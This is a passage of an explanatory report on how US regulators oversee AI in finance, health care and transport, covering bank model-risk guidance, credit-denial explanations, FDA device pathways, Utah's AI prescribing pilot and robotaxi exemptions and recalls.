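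| Credit unions | The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) and state agencies |
| Consumer lending | The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which examines banks with more than $10 billion in assets and some nonbank lenders |
| Brokers and investment advisers | The SEC, and for brokers also FINRA, an industry body that the SEC oversees |
| Futures and other derivatives | The Commodity Futures Trading Commission |
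| Insurers | State insurance departments |

Most financial laws regulate an activity regardless of the tools a company uses, so the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 covers a neural network's loan decisions as well as a loan officer's. Most of the regulators GAO interviewed thought they already had enough authority to supervise AI, according to the law firm Orrick (2025).

New rules aimed at algorithms are rare. In 2024, six agencies finished a rule on computer models that estimate home values, because Congress had ordered them to in 2010. Lenders that use these models for mortgages must test samples of the estimates, guard against manipulation and comply with anti-discrimination law.

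State insurance regulators have also mostly relied on existing law. In December 2023 their national association published a model bulletin reminding insurers that bans on unfair discrimination cover decisions made with AI and asking them to keep a written program for managing their use of AI. About half the states have adopted the bulletin.

### Checking a bank's models

Banks used statistical models to price loans and spot fraud long before machine learning became common. In April 2011 the Fed and the OCC issued guidance, known at the Fed as SR 11-7, on "model risk", the danger of losses or bad decisions when a model is wrong or misused. The FDIC adopted the guidance in 2017.

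Under the SR 11-7 guidance, a bank that built a model to predict how many borrowers would default was to have it validated before use by people who had not built it and had no stake in its approval. They would examine its assumptions and data, then test it on loans not used to build it. The bank also needed "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts with enough knowledge, independence and influence to get the model changed. After launch, staff would compare predictions with results. If the model predicted a default rate of 3 percent and the actual rate was 5 percent, the bank was to find out why and perhaps rebuild the model. The guidance called for a review of every model at least once a year.

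The three agencies replaced SR 11-7 on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps validation, effective challenge and monitoring, but lets banks adjust them to the importance of each model. It drops the yearly review and is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Non-compliance with the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism", but examiners can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

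There is a good case for some of this. A model that forecasts how many customers will visit a branch does not need the same scrutiny as one that approves mortgages. The bank trade group CBA (2025) had asked for clearer guidance on models and vendors, not an overhaul. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, favors lighter oversight of low-risk AI, according to Campbell's *Bowman* (2026). But examiners lose leverage if they have to wait until a weak process becomes unsafe. In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap other recent limits on examiners' criticism of banks, arguing that the limits could obstruct oversight of AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

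### Models that learn, and models from vendors

Validation works best on a model that doesn't change. If a bank validates a fraud model in January and the model retrains itself every week, the bank is using a different model by June. Monitoring can catch some of the changes. In fraud detection, the bank may learn within days whether an alert was right. But a borrower can take a year or more to default, so a credit model could make many bad loans before defaults reveal a problem. A careful bank therefore watches for changes in the applicants and in the model's scores as well, and limits how far the model can change without a new review.

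It is also harder to judge whether a complex model's reasoning is sound. The 2026 guidance says a bank may learn less from studying a model's theory than from comparing it with other models or using interpretability measures, which estimate how inputs affect a result.

The guidance expects a bank to understand a vendor's model, validate it and monitor its results, even if the vendor refuses to share its code or training data. The bank can do much of this without either by running past applications through the model and comparing its scores with whether the borrowers repaid. If the vendor trained the model on those same borrowers, the test would overstate the model's accuracy, and the bank cannot easily tell whether this happened.

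The largest gap is generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies excluded because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". For these, the agencies told banks to rely on their own risk management. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) promised a request for public information on these systems "in the near future". It is unclear whether the agencies have issued it.

The exclusion leaves banks without shared guidance for the systems they understand least. Examiners have partly filled the gap by questioning banks about AI. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that examiners ask about governance, vendors and ways to shut a system down. By October, three US regulators were also asking about Chinese-developed models and control of autonomous agents, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and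 Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

On November 4 the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for "super intelligence", the government's new name for AI. The framework applies mainly to generative systems and agents. Scrutiny depends more on the consequences of failure than on technical sophistication. A simple program that can move customers' money may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal memos. The framework suggests limits on what an agent may do, human review of serious decisions, and tested ways to stop the system and recover. It creates no new requirements for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

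In September, the national association of state bank examiners published separate guidance for them on AI, with questions to ask and levels of risk. State agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026).

### Why did the model refuse the loan?

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles an applicant who is refused credit to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. A lender cannot simply say that the applicant's score was too low.

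Suppose a lender approves applicants who score at least 60. A typical approved borrower scores 70, and one applicant scores 53. In a simple points system, the lender can attribute 9 points of the 17-point difference to high card balances, 5 to a short time in the current job, and 3 to low income. It would give card balances and time in the job as the main reasons for denying the application.

A machine-learning model can also score combinations of factors. Suppose low income lowers an applicant's score by 5 points, while high card balances and a short time in the job have no effect separately but lower it by 12 points together. The applicant still scores 53, but the reasons now depend on how the lender calculates them.

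| Method | Card balances | Time in job | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start with the applicant and change one input to the typical value | 12 | 12 | 5 |
| Start with the typical borrower and change one input to the applicant's value | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Change the inputs one at a time in every possible order, and average the effects | 6 | 6 | 5 |

The averages in the bottom row are Shapley values, a popular way to explain machine-learning models. They add up to the full 17 points, which makes them look more definitive than they are. Starting from the typical borrower makes income the only reason for the refusal. If the applicant then got a raise to the typical income, the score would rise only to 58, and the lender would refuse again. Paying down the cards instead would raise it to 65, enough for approval.

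The official commentary on Regulation B does not require any one method of choosing reasons. Changing the comparison group can also change which reasons the lender lists. If the lender compared this applicant with all applicants, and most of them had similar incomes, income would no longer be on the list.

Even a correct calculation can produce a poor explanation if the label is vague. An applicant learns little from "purchasing history" if the decision depended on purchases at a particular kind of store. A list of reasons also does not show whether an input stands in for race or sex. A lender can test its explanations by changing the stated inputs and checking whether the decision changes, but this does not show whether the model is fair.

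### The CFPB's withdrawn guidance

In 2022 the CFPB advised enforcement agencies that using a complex algorithm does not excuse a lender from giving specific reasons for refusing credit. The sample form in Regulation B lists 23 such reasons and has a space for another, according to the National Law Review's *CFPB Issues Guidance on Credit Denials by Lenders Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB said lenders could not rely on this checklist if it did not give their actual reasons.

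*CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law* (Mogilnicki and Stein, 2023) argues that the circular conflicts with existing law and creates uncertainty. The objection has some merit on how much detail lenders must give, since the official commentary says they need not explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. But Regulation B already warned lenders not to tick the closest reason on the form if it was not the one they used.

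The CFPB withdrew both documents on May 12, 2025, along with 65 others. The withdrawal is not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*. The consumer law group NCLC notes that the bureau did not dispute the guidance's content. Lenders still have to give specific reasons because the statute and Regulation B require it, but they have less official help in applying that requirement to AI.

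### Unequal results without intent

On April 22, 2026, the CFPB published a rule removing disparate impact liability from Regulation B, which bans discrimination in lending. Under disparate impact, a lender could be liable for unequal results without proof of intent. The rule took effect on July 21.

Suppose a credit model refuses 40 percent of Black applicants and 20 percent of white applicants. The lender finds another version that is almost as accurate but refuses 25 percent of Black applicants and the same 20 percent of white applicants. Under the old rule, the CFPB could have challenged the lender for keeping the first model. Now the bureau will look for intentional discrimination, such as choosing an input because it stands in for race.

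According to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026), the bureau reasons that the law's phrase "on the basis of" does not refer to an action's effects. The Trump administration also argues that disparate impact pushes companies to consider race in order to balance their results. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) argues that the rule severely weakens the bureau's fair lending enforcement.

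A test of intent is poorly suited to machine learning, however the statute is read, because a model can find a harmful pattern that no employee chose or noticed. A lender that never looks for such a pattern leaves little evidence of intent. AI can also widen access to credit. One AI provider told GAO that credit unions using its model reported 40 percent more approvals for women and people of color. The provider was describing its own product, and the best way to check the claim would be to compare results across groups, as disparate-impact analysis does.

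Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau's rule, and since *Loper Bright* judges need not defer to the bureau's interpretation of the statute. Mortgage applicants can also sue under the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court held in 2015 to cover disparate impact, as some state laws do.

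### The SEC rule that failed

In July 2023 the SEC voted 3 to 2 to propose a rule on conflicts of interest in the use of "predictive data analytics" by brokers and investment advisers. For example, a trading app that earns money on each trade might use a model that learns which notifications make customers trade more, even when trading less would leave them better off. The rule would have required the firm to look for such conflicts and eliminate or neutralize any that put its interests ahead of investors', rather than only disclose them.

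Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chairman, and other supporters argued that software can exploit a conflict of interest across millions of customers at once, and that disclosure does little good when a model keeps changing how it influences each person. Opponents, including the two dissenting commissioners, said firms already had to act in their customers' best interests. They also objected to the definition of covered technology, which included almost any method of predicting or guiding investment behavior, possibly even ordinary spreadsheets.

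The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, under a new chairman, along with 13 others. The critics were right that it covered far too much. But Regulation Best Interest, the main conduct rule for brokers, applies when a broker makes a recommendation, and a notification that encourages trading without suggesting a particular investment may not count as one. A narrower rule could have covered such notifications.

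The SEC can still punish lies about AI under older laws. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid $400,000 in total to settle charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI.

### Vendors and shared models

GAO's 2025 report found the clearest gap at the NCUA. The agency's guidance on models was too limited to help credit unions manage AI, and the agency lacked the power to examine their technology vendors. In 2015, GAO had asked Congress to consider granting that power. Bank regulators can examine certain vendors and require corrections, according to America's Credit Unions' *Government Accountability Office Report on AI and Financial Services*. The NCUA agreed to review its guidance but warned that vendor oversight could strain small credit unions' relationships with their vendors. Examining one vendor centrally would probably be cheaper than expecting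 hundreds of small credit unions to investigate it themselves.

A second danger is that many companies will depend on the same few models. If ten banks buy the same credit model, a mistake in it may lead all ten to make the same bad loans and refuse the same good borrowers. Each bank could validate the model properly without knowing how many competitors use it. Under model risk guidance, a bank should consider dependencies among its own models, but someone else has to check for shared dependencies across the industry.

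Fed Governor Michael Barr warned in November 2026 that traders using similar AI models could move together and disrupt markets, according to Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026). He also said AI agents could speed up bank runs by moving deposits faster than banks can respond, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). In the Fed's latest survey for its Financial Stability Report, 87 percent of contacts named AI as a risk to the financial system. The survey measures concern rather than the likelihood of a crisis, and the concerns include cyberattacks and a fall in AI companies' share prices. In July, a draft Treasury report warned of a market bust, according to PYMNTS's *US Treasury Report Warns AI Bubble Could Trigger Economic Shockwaves* (2026). Checking banks' models would do little to prevent such a bust.

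The Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings the federal regulators together under the Treasury Secretary, is the natural body to track shared dependence. It announced an AI working group in December 2025. At its September 29, 2026, meeting, Treasury staff described the financial system as resilient (*Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring*, 2026). Four weeks earlier, the Financial Stability Board, an international body, had called cyber risk from frontier AI the "most immediate concern" for global finance. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, told companies to prepare for several of them, or a technology they share, to fail at once (Martin, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*, 2026).

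*AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to go further on AI agents than the federal banking agencies have. Regulators could start by collecting comparable data on which AI models and cloud providers each large institution relies on for important work. Without that data, they cannot measure the risk created by institutions depending on the same models and providers.

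## How is AI regulated in health care?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI that counts as a medical device, and its public list of these devices had 1,614 entries by September 2026. Almost all of them reached the market because the FDA found them equivalent to an earlier device. In January 2026, the FDA reduced its oversight of software that advises doctors. It has no settled policy on generative AI. States decide who may practice medicine.

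### Devices and routes to market

Federal law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, prevent, cure or mitigate disease. This includes programs that look for tumors on scans but not programs that schedule appointments.

FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most Class I devices need no review before sale, most Class II devices need clearance, and Class III devices, which carry the highest risk, generally need full approval. There are three main routes to market:

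- **510(k) clearance.** The maker shows that its product is as safe and effective as a device already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions about safety or effectiveness.
- **De Novo classification.** This route is for a new kind of device with low or moderate risk and no predicate. In 2018 FDA used it to authorize IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the image. Later products can use a De Novo device as their predicate.
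- **Premarket approval.** The maker of a high-risk device must prove that it is safe and effective, usually with clinical studies of the device itself.

IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Authorization Pathways* (2026) sorts FDA's list by route:

| Route | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | 1,553 | 96.2% |
| De Novo | 40 | 2.5% |
| Premarket approval | 21 | 1.3% |

The FDA warns that its list of authorized AI devices is incomplete. Authorizations have grown quickly, reaching 331 in 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. About three-quarters of the devices are for radiology.

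### Software that advises doctors

In 2016 Congress exempted some decision support software from the definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on that exemption. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyze medical images, signals from test instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, single lab results or clinical guidelines.
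3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for a recommendation, so that he or she does not have to rely mainly on the software.

Under its previous guidance, from 2022, FDA treated software as a device if it gave a single recommendation or a risk score for a specific disease. Critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that FDA had added conditions not in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

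Under its revised guidance of January 2026, FDA will not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Such software is still legally a device, so FDA could start enforcing the rules again without a new law. The National Law Review points out that the guidance does not explain how FDA will judge whether only one option was appropriate. FDA also revised the guidance without first asking for public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size.

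### A tool that warns of sepsis

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can kill within hours or days. Small design choices can change how the FDA regulates sepsis software. The table applies the 2026 guidance to six possible designs.

| Design | Likely treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Checks hospital records and alerts staff to possible sepsis | Device | Staff have little time to check the reasoning |
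| Does the same with continuous heart-rate readings | Device | It also analyzes a pattern |
| Estimates the risk of serious infection over the next year from age, diagnoses and past infections, and explains the result | Device, but FDA probably would not enforce the rules | The score is not urgent and uses well-understood information |
| Gives a doctor a list of follow-up options for a recovered patient, with the guidelines behind each | Exempt | The doctor has time and information to choose |
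| Gives the doctor the same list without showing what information it used | Device | The doctor cannot check the basis |
| Gives the list to the patient | Device, though FDA may not enforce the rules if the risk is low | The exemption covers only tools for professionals |

The first row is the clearest, because FDA (2026) specifically lists software that detects sepsis and alerts a health professional as a device. The type of algorithm does not determine whether the software is a device in any of these cases, since even a simple formula can be one, and a complex model can be exempt if its maker explains it well enough.

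On April 30, 2026, FDA cleared a sepsis tool from Bayesian Health. The tool uses 115 kinds of patient information and displays "Sepsis Risk High" when it predicts sepsis within 24 hours. Its predicate was Sepsis ImmunoScore, which FDA had authorized through the De Novo pathway in 2024.

The clearance documents from FDA (2026) describe two "substantially equivalent" products that differ widely. ImmunoScore uses up to 22 inputs to make one prediction for patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture. Bayesian's tool makes predictions throughout the stay of any adult patient in acute care, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis. Monitoring everyone could catch cases that doctors miss, but it creates many more chances for false alarms. FDA can ask for test data on such differences, so a 510(k) review may involve much more than comparing product descriptions.

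Hospitals were using sepsis software long before either authorization. In 2021, researchers tested a widely used tool from the health records company Epic Systems. According to MedTech Dive, it scored 63 percent on how often it ranked a patient who developed sepsis above one who did not, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

### Updating a model after authorization

Medical device manufacturers normally need a new FDA submission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This requirement discourages improvements to AI models, which developers can retrain whenever they have new data. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review certain future changes in advance.

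Suppose a company sells software that looks for collapsed lungs on adults' chest X-rays. It might use a plan as follows:

1. **Describe the changes.** The company proposes to retrain the model twice a year on new X-rays from adults. It does not propose to add other diseases or children.
2. **Set the tests.** Each new version must find at least 90 percent of collapsed lungs and wrongly flag no more than 15 percent of healthy patients. The company will test it on X-rays from several hospitals that it did not use for training, and check men, women and different age groups separately.
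3. **Assess the effects.** The company explains what could go wrong, such as better results at one hospital hiding worse results at another, and how its tests would detect the problem.
4. **Get FDA's agreement.** FDA reviews the plan as part of the application for the device.
5. **Retrain and test.** If a new version finds 93 percent of cases and wrongly flags 12 percent of healthy patients, the company can release it without another application. If it finds 95 percent but wrongly flags 20 percent, the company cannot release it under the plan.
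6. **Return to FDA for anything else.** To use the software on children, the company needs a new submission.

This is stricter than the guidance for banks, which does not require a regulator to agree to a model's limits in advance. FDA authorized the first plans in 2020, before Congress gave it explicit authority. Only about 10 percent of new AI clearances had a plan by 2025, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA Approved AI Medical Devices List*, and Bayesian's sepsis tool does not have one. A company may not know which changes it will want, and writing a plan takes work that is wasted unless the company later uses it.

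### Generative AI and health chatbots

MedTech Dive reported that, as of September 2026, no medical device on the US market used generative AI in a regulated way. These models are hard to test because they can answer the same question differently each time, and users can ask them almost anything.

In August 2026 FDA sought advice through a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which does not change policy. It proposes judging risk by what the software does and how much harm a wrong output could cause. Software that explains a cholesterol result would rank low, while an AI agent that changed a patient's insulin dose by itself would rank high. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA did not specify how much evidence each level of risk would require.

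Many of these products will run on a general model from another company, and that company could change the product's behavior by updating the model. FDA would still hold the device's maker responsible. The agency suggests that model developers could voluntarily file technical information with it, which device makers could then cite in their own applications. It also asks how device makers could detect and control updates to the underlying model.

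Chatbots for the public raise the more basic question of whether they are medical devices at all. Software that recommends treatment to patients does not qualify for the decision support exemption, but FDA chooses not to enforce device rules for many low-risk products. Whether software is a device also depends on how its maker intends it to be used. A company can sell a chatbot for general use and tell people not to rely on it for diagnosis, even though many will ask it about their symptoms. FDA's paper does not settle when such a product becomes a device.

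FDA's advisers discussed AI for mental health in November 2025, but AuntMinnie reports that at the end of that year FDA's list had no AI device reviewed by a psychiatry panel. Regulation of wellness products is also unclear. In January 2026, FDA said a wearable could estimate blood pressure without agency review if its maker sold it only for wellness and met other conditions. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that such a product may suggest seeing a doctor but may not describe the reading as abnormal.

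The FDA received more than 500 comments on its generative AI paper (RAPS, *GenAI*). In October it made AI a priority for new guidance in fiscal 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The FDA took years to issue its main guidance on AI devices after publishing its first discussion paper on them in 2019, so a final policy on generative AI could also take years.

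### How well did makers test authorized devices?

Researchers have found large gaps in the public summaries of FDA's decisions. A study of all 903 AI devices on FDA's list through August 2024 found that about half had no reported study of clinical performance, according to IntuitionLabs. The summaries for almost a quarter of the 903 included an explicit statement that no performance study had been done. A separate analysis of 1,357 devices found only three whose makers had evaluated outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or hospital readmission.

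The other devices may still work despite these figures. FDA reviewers see confidential material that the summaries leave out, and a program that measures organs on a scan may not need a trial of whether patients live longer. But a hospital buying a device usually has to rely on the public information. It also needs to know whether the device's alerts change treatment, because even an accurate alert doesn't help patients if nurses ignore it.

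Recalls provide some evidence of how AI devices perform in actual use. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) found 182 recalls involving 60 of 950 devices, or about 6 percent. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorization, and devices without reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause.

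A recall can mean a software fix instead of removal from the market, so recall figures do not measure how many patients were harmed. They also exclude problems that nobody noticed or reported. Still, the number of early recalls suggests that better testing before sale would have caught some of the faults.

### Health records and insurers

HHS, the health department that includes FDA, also certifies electronic health record software. Since January 2025, developers of certified software have had to provide a "model card" for the predictive tools they supply with it. The card describes things such as the tool's training data, its intended use and how the developer tested it for accuracy and fairness. The rule can cover tools exempt from FDA review.

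HHS has proposed ending the model card requirement. The change is part of *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, a proposal from ASTP/ONC, the HHS office that runs the certification program. It would remove 34 of the program's 60 criteria and revise seven others. The office argues that nobody has shown the cards to be useful in clinical practice, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The proposal was still pending in August 2026, and it is unclear whether HHS has adopted it since.

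The office may be right that few doctors read model cards during a busy shift. The cards are more useful to a hospital's purchasing staff, who can check before buying a tool whether the developer trained it on patients like the hospital's own. Without the rule, the staff would have to negotiate for that information, which is easier for a large hospital system than for a small rural hospital.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), part of HHS, also limits how some insurers use algorithms. Private insurers in the Medicare Advantage program, which covers older and disabled people, may use AI to assist with coverage decisions, but they must consider each patient's circumstances. If software predicts that a patient will need 14 days in a nursing facility, the insurer cannot stop paying on day 15 because of the prediction alone. A qualified health professional must review any refusal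 based on medical need. These rules do not cover employers' health plans.

CMS itself uses AI for similar decisions. In January 2026, it started a pilot in six states in which contractors use AI to help review requests for certain services under traditional Medicare. A clinician must make any decision to refuse a request.

### Utah's AI prescriptions

On October 5, 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot that lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue first-time prescriptions for acne. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), prices start at $4.99 a month, and a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, a doctor reviews each prescription after it is issued, and later checks a weekly sample.

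Utah had already given a more limited permission in January, when it allowed an AI system from the company Doctronic to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the list includes psychiatric drugs and birth control. The state's agreement with each company relaxes state rules under set conditions.

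States license doctors and decide who may prescribe, and most of their laws assume that the prescriber is human, according to Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*. The FDA regulates the product, so Utah can relax its licensing rules for Nolla's AI-based prescription renewals but cannot waive federal device law. During the first stage, when a doctor approves each prescription, the system resembles decision support software, which can be exempt from that law. Once patients receive prescriptions before a doctor reviews them, the system no longer qualifies for the exemption. The FDA could then require authorization or decide that the risk is too low to enforce the rules. It is unclear whether the agency has taken a position on Nolla.

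The Healthy Technology Act, a House bill from 2025, would let AI prescribe a drug only if the state allowed it and the FDA had authorized the system.

Acne creams are a sensible place to start because most mistakes would be minor. Supporters hope that AI prescribing will help people who can't easily see a doctor. Physicians have warned of risks to patients (Nolan, 2026, *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs, physicians warn*). The review stages will reveal common errors but not rare ones. Even if none of the first 500 patients had a serious problem, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1 in 170. The results will also provide little evidence about drugs for depression or diabetes, where a mistake could do far more harm.

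### Too slow or too thin?

Businesses worry about delay. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that poorly designed rules could discourage investment and keep useful products from patients. Bayesian's sepsis tool took 420 days from application to clearance, including any time the company spent answering the FDA's questions. Sepsis kills nearly 270,000 Americans a year, so if a tool prevented one in every thousand of those deaths, a year's delay would mean about 270 more deaths.

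That calculation holds only if the tool works, and Epic's experience shows why FDA should check. A weak sepsis model can miss patients, and its false alarms can distract staff from people who need help. The recalls and missing clinical studies also support critics who think the review is too thin. Gonzalez and Newberger agree that FDA has sometimes been too strict with low-risk software, but they still ask whether the 2026 changes put innovation ahead of patient safety.

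A company may spend months on an application for review without ever testing whether its product helps patients. Delay is hardest to justify for routine updates, and wider use of change control plans would reduce it. Weak evidence is most worrying when software influences urgent decisions, because staff have little time to catch its mistakes.

The FDA has asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product is sold in return for closer monitoring afterward. This could get useful tools to patients sooner, but hospitals and manufacturers would have to measure and report results, and the FDA would have to act quickly on bad ones. Otherwise, patients would bear the extra risk without the monitoring meant to justify it.

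## How is AI regulated in transport?

Two agencies in the Department of Transportation regulate new technology at different stages. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) lets carmakers certify their own vehicles and acts afterward, through investigations and recalls. Driverless taxis therefore operate in several US cities although no federal test measures how well they drive. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an airliner's design before the aircraft can carry passengers, and it has no settled method for approving machine learning in an aircraft's most critical systems.

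### How a car reaches the road

Under a 1966 law, NHTSA writes Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards on matters such as brakes, lights and crash protection. The process then has five steps:

1. The maker decides that its vehicle meets every standard and attaches a label certifying this. NHTSA does not approve the vehicle.
2. NHTSA buys a sample of vehicles and tests them.
3. Its staff look for patterns in complaints and crash reports. If they find one, they open a preliminary evaluation, which can lead to a longer engineering analysis.
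4. A maker that finds a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days and fix the defect for free. This is a recall, although for software the remedy is often an update sent over the internet.
5. If the maker refuses, NHTSA can order a recall and seek penalties.

The standards do not cover driving skill. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) quotes a NHTSA brake proposal that treats whether a car brakes "appropriately given a specific driving scenario" as a separate question. Waymo, the Alphabet company that dominates the US robotaxi market, uses cars with steering wheels and pedals. Those cars meet the standards, so Waymo needs no federal permission to run them without a driver.

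A company can also retrain its driving software and install the new version across its fleet without NHTSA's approval, whereas a maker of medical AI needs the FDA's advance agreement for significant changes. Not needing approval lets companies fix faults quickly, but a version that handles flooded streets better might handle school buses worse, and NHTSA would probably find out only from later incidents.

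### Cars without steering wheels

A company that leaves the steering wheel and pedals out of a vehicle needs permission, because many standards assume a human driver. Zoox, which Amazon owns, builds a robotaxi without either. In 2022, Zoox itself certified that the vehicle met the standards, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon's Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*. NHTSA disagreed and opened an investigation. It closed the case in August 2025 by granting an exemption for demonstrations, on the condition that Zoox remove or cover its claims of compliance. The exemption allowed Zoox to carry passengers but not to charge them.

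To charge for rides, Zoox needed an exemption under Part 555 of the federal rules. Such an exemption covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. NHTSA's *Notice of grant of application for temporary exemption* waives parts of eight standards, including those on mirrors, wipers and brakes, on the grounds that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies. NHTSA announced the exemption, the first for a robotaxi without human controls, on July 30, 2026. Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops, keep its remote operators in the United States and publish maps of where it operates, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026).

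NHTSA will also issue "Operational Authorizations" that can expand as the technology matures. Oddly, Zoox's driving software gets closer federal supervision than Waymo's because Zoox's vehicle lacks some equipment that only a human driver would use.

Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) raises the concern that NHTSA will shape its rules around Zoox, because the agency promised oversight that can evolve "as Zoox's technology advances". That phrase describes the conditions on Zoox's own exemption, so it is weak evidence of favoritism in the general standards. Being first is still an advantage. The cap on exempt vehicles makes it hard for any company that needs an exemption to reach the scale of an ordinary carmaker.

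### The states' part

States license drivers, register vehicles and enforce traffic law, and they make most decisions about where driverless cars may operate. Zoox still needs state and local approval to charge for rides. California requires permits for driverless operation. In April 2026 it made it possible for self-driving trucks to operate there, a change the Teamsters union is challenging in court. Washington, D.C., still required a human driver in summer 2026, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*.

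State and federal governments can both respond to the same event. If a robotaxi illegally passes a stopped school bus, the state can treat it as a traffic violation, while NHTSA can treat it as evidence of a defect in every car running that software (Fischer, 2026, *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*).

### From crash reports to a recall

In June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, which do all the driving under certain conditions. The order also covers driver assistance systems that steer and control speed while a person supervises. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Companies originally had one day to report the most serious crashes.

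NHTSA amended the order in 2021, 2023 and June 2025. The June 2025 amendment extended the deadline for reporting serious crashes to five days, set a $1,000 damage threshold for reporting minor crashes of automated vehicles, and dropped the requirement to report driver-assistance crashes solely because a vehicle needed towing. Covington calls these changes modest. NHTSA still uses the reports, which in May 2026 helped prompt an investigation of Avride, a robotaxi company operating in Texas, over how its cars change lanes and respond to obstacles.

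Between 2022 and 2024, Waymo's cars hit chains, gates and similar barriers 16 times, injuring no one.

- **May 2024:** NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation after 22 reports of Waymo cars hitting objects or apparently breaking traffic rules. It soon added nine more incidents.
- **November and December 2024:** Waymo installed new software that made collisions with such barriers less likely.
- **May 2025:** Waymo filed a recall covering 1,212 vehicles, all of which already had the update.
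- **July 2025:** NHTSA closed the investigation.

Waymo made the repair about six months before the recall, so the recall did not make any car safer. It did put the defect on public record and give NHTSA a formal account of the cause and the remedy. But Waymo did not need NHTSA's approval before using the new software to carry passengers.

In July 2026, NHTSA warned developers that a driverless car that cannot safely interact with emergency crews is "a danger to the general public", according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. Zoox then recalled its whole fleet of 105 vehicles, which might not detect heavy smoke, to update their software.

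### What crash reports can show

Crash reports are useful for finding a repeated fault, such as hitting gates, but they are a poor way to compare companies' safety because the order does not require companies to report how far their vehicles drive. For example, a company with 20 crashes over 1 million miles has four times the crash rate of one with 50 crashes over 10 million miles, but would look safer from the number of crashes alone.

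Differences in reporting add to the problem. A robotaxi's cameras and sensors record even a slight scrape, while many human drivers never report one. Carmakers may not learn of a driver-assistance crash unless the car transmits data or a customer complains. A crash report also doesn't establish fault, since a robotaxi can be hit from behind while waiting at a red light. Crash reports omit any harm a car causes without a collision, which may be serious if it blocks a fire engine.

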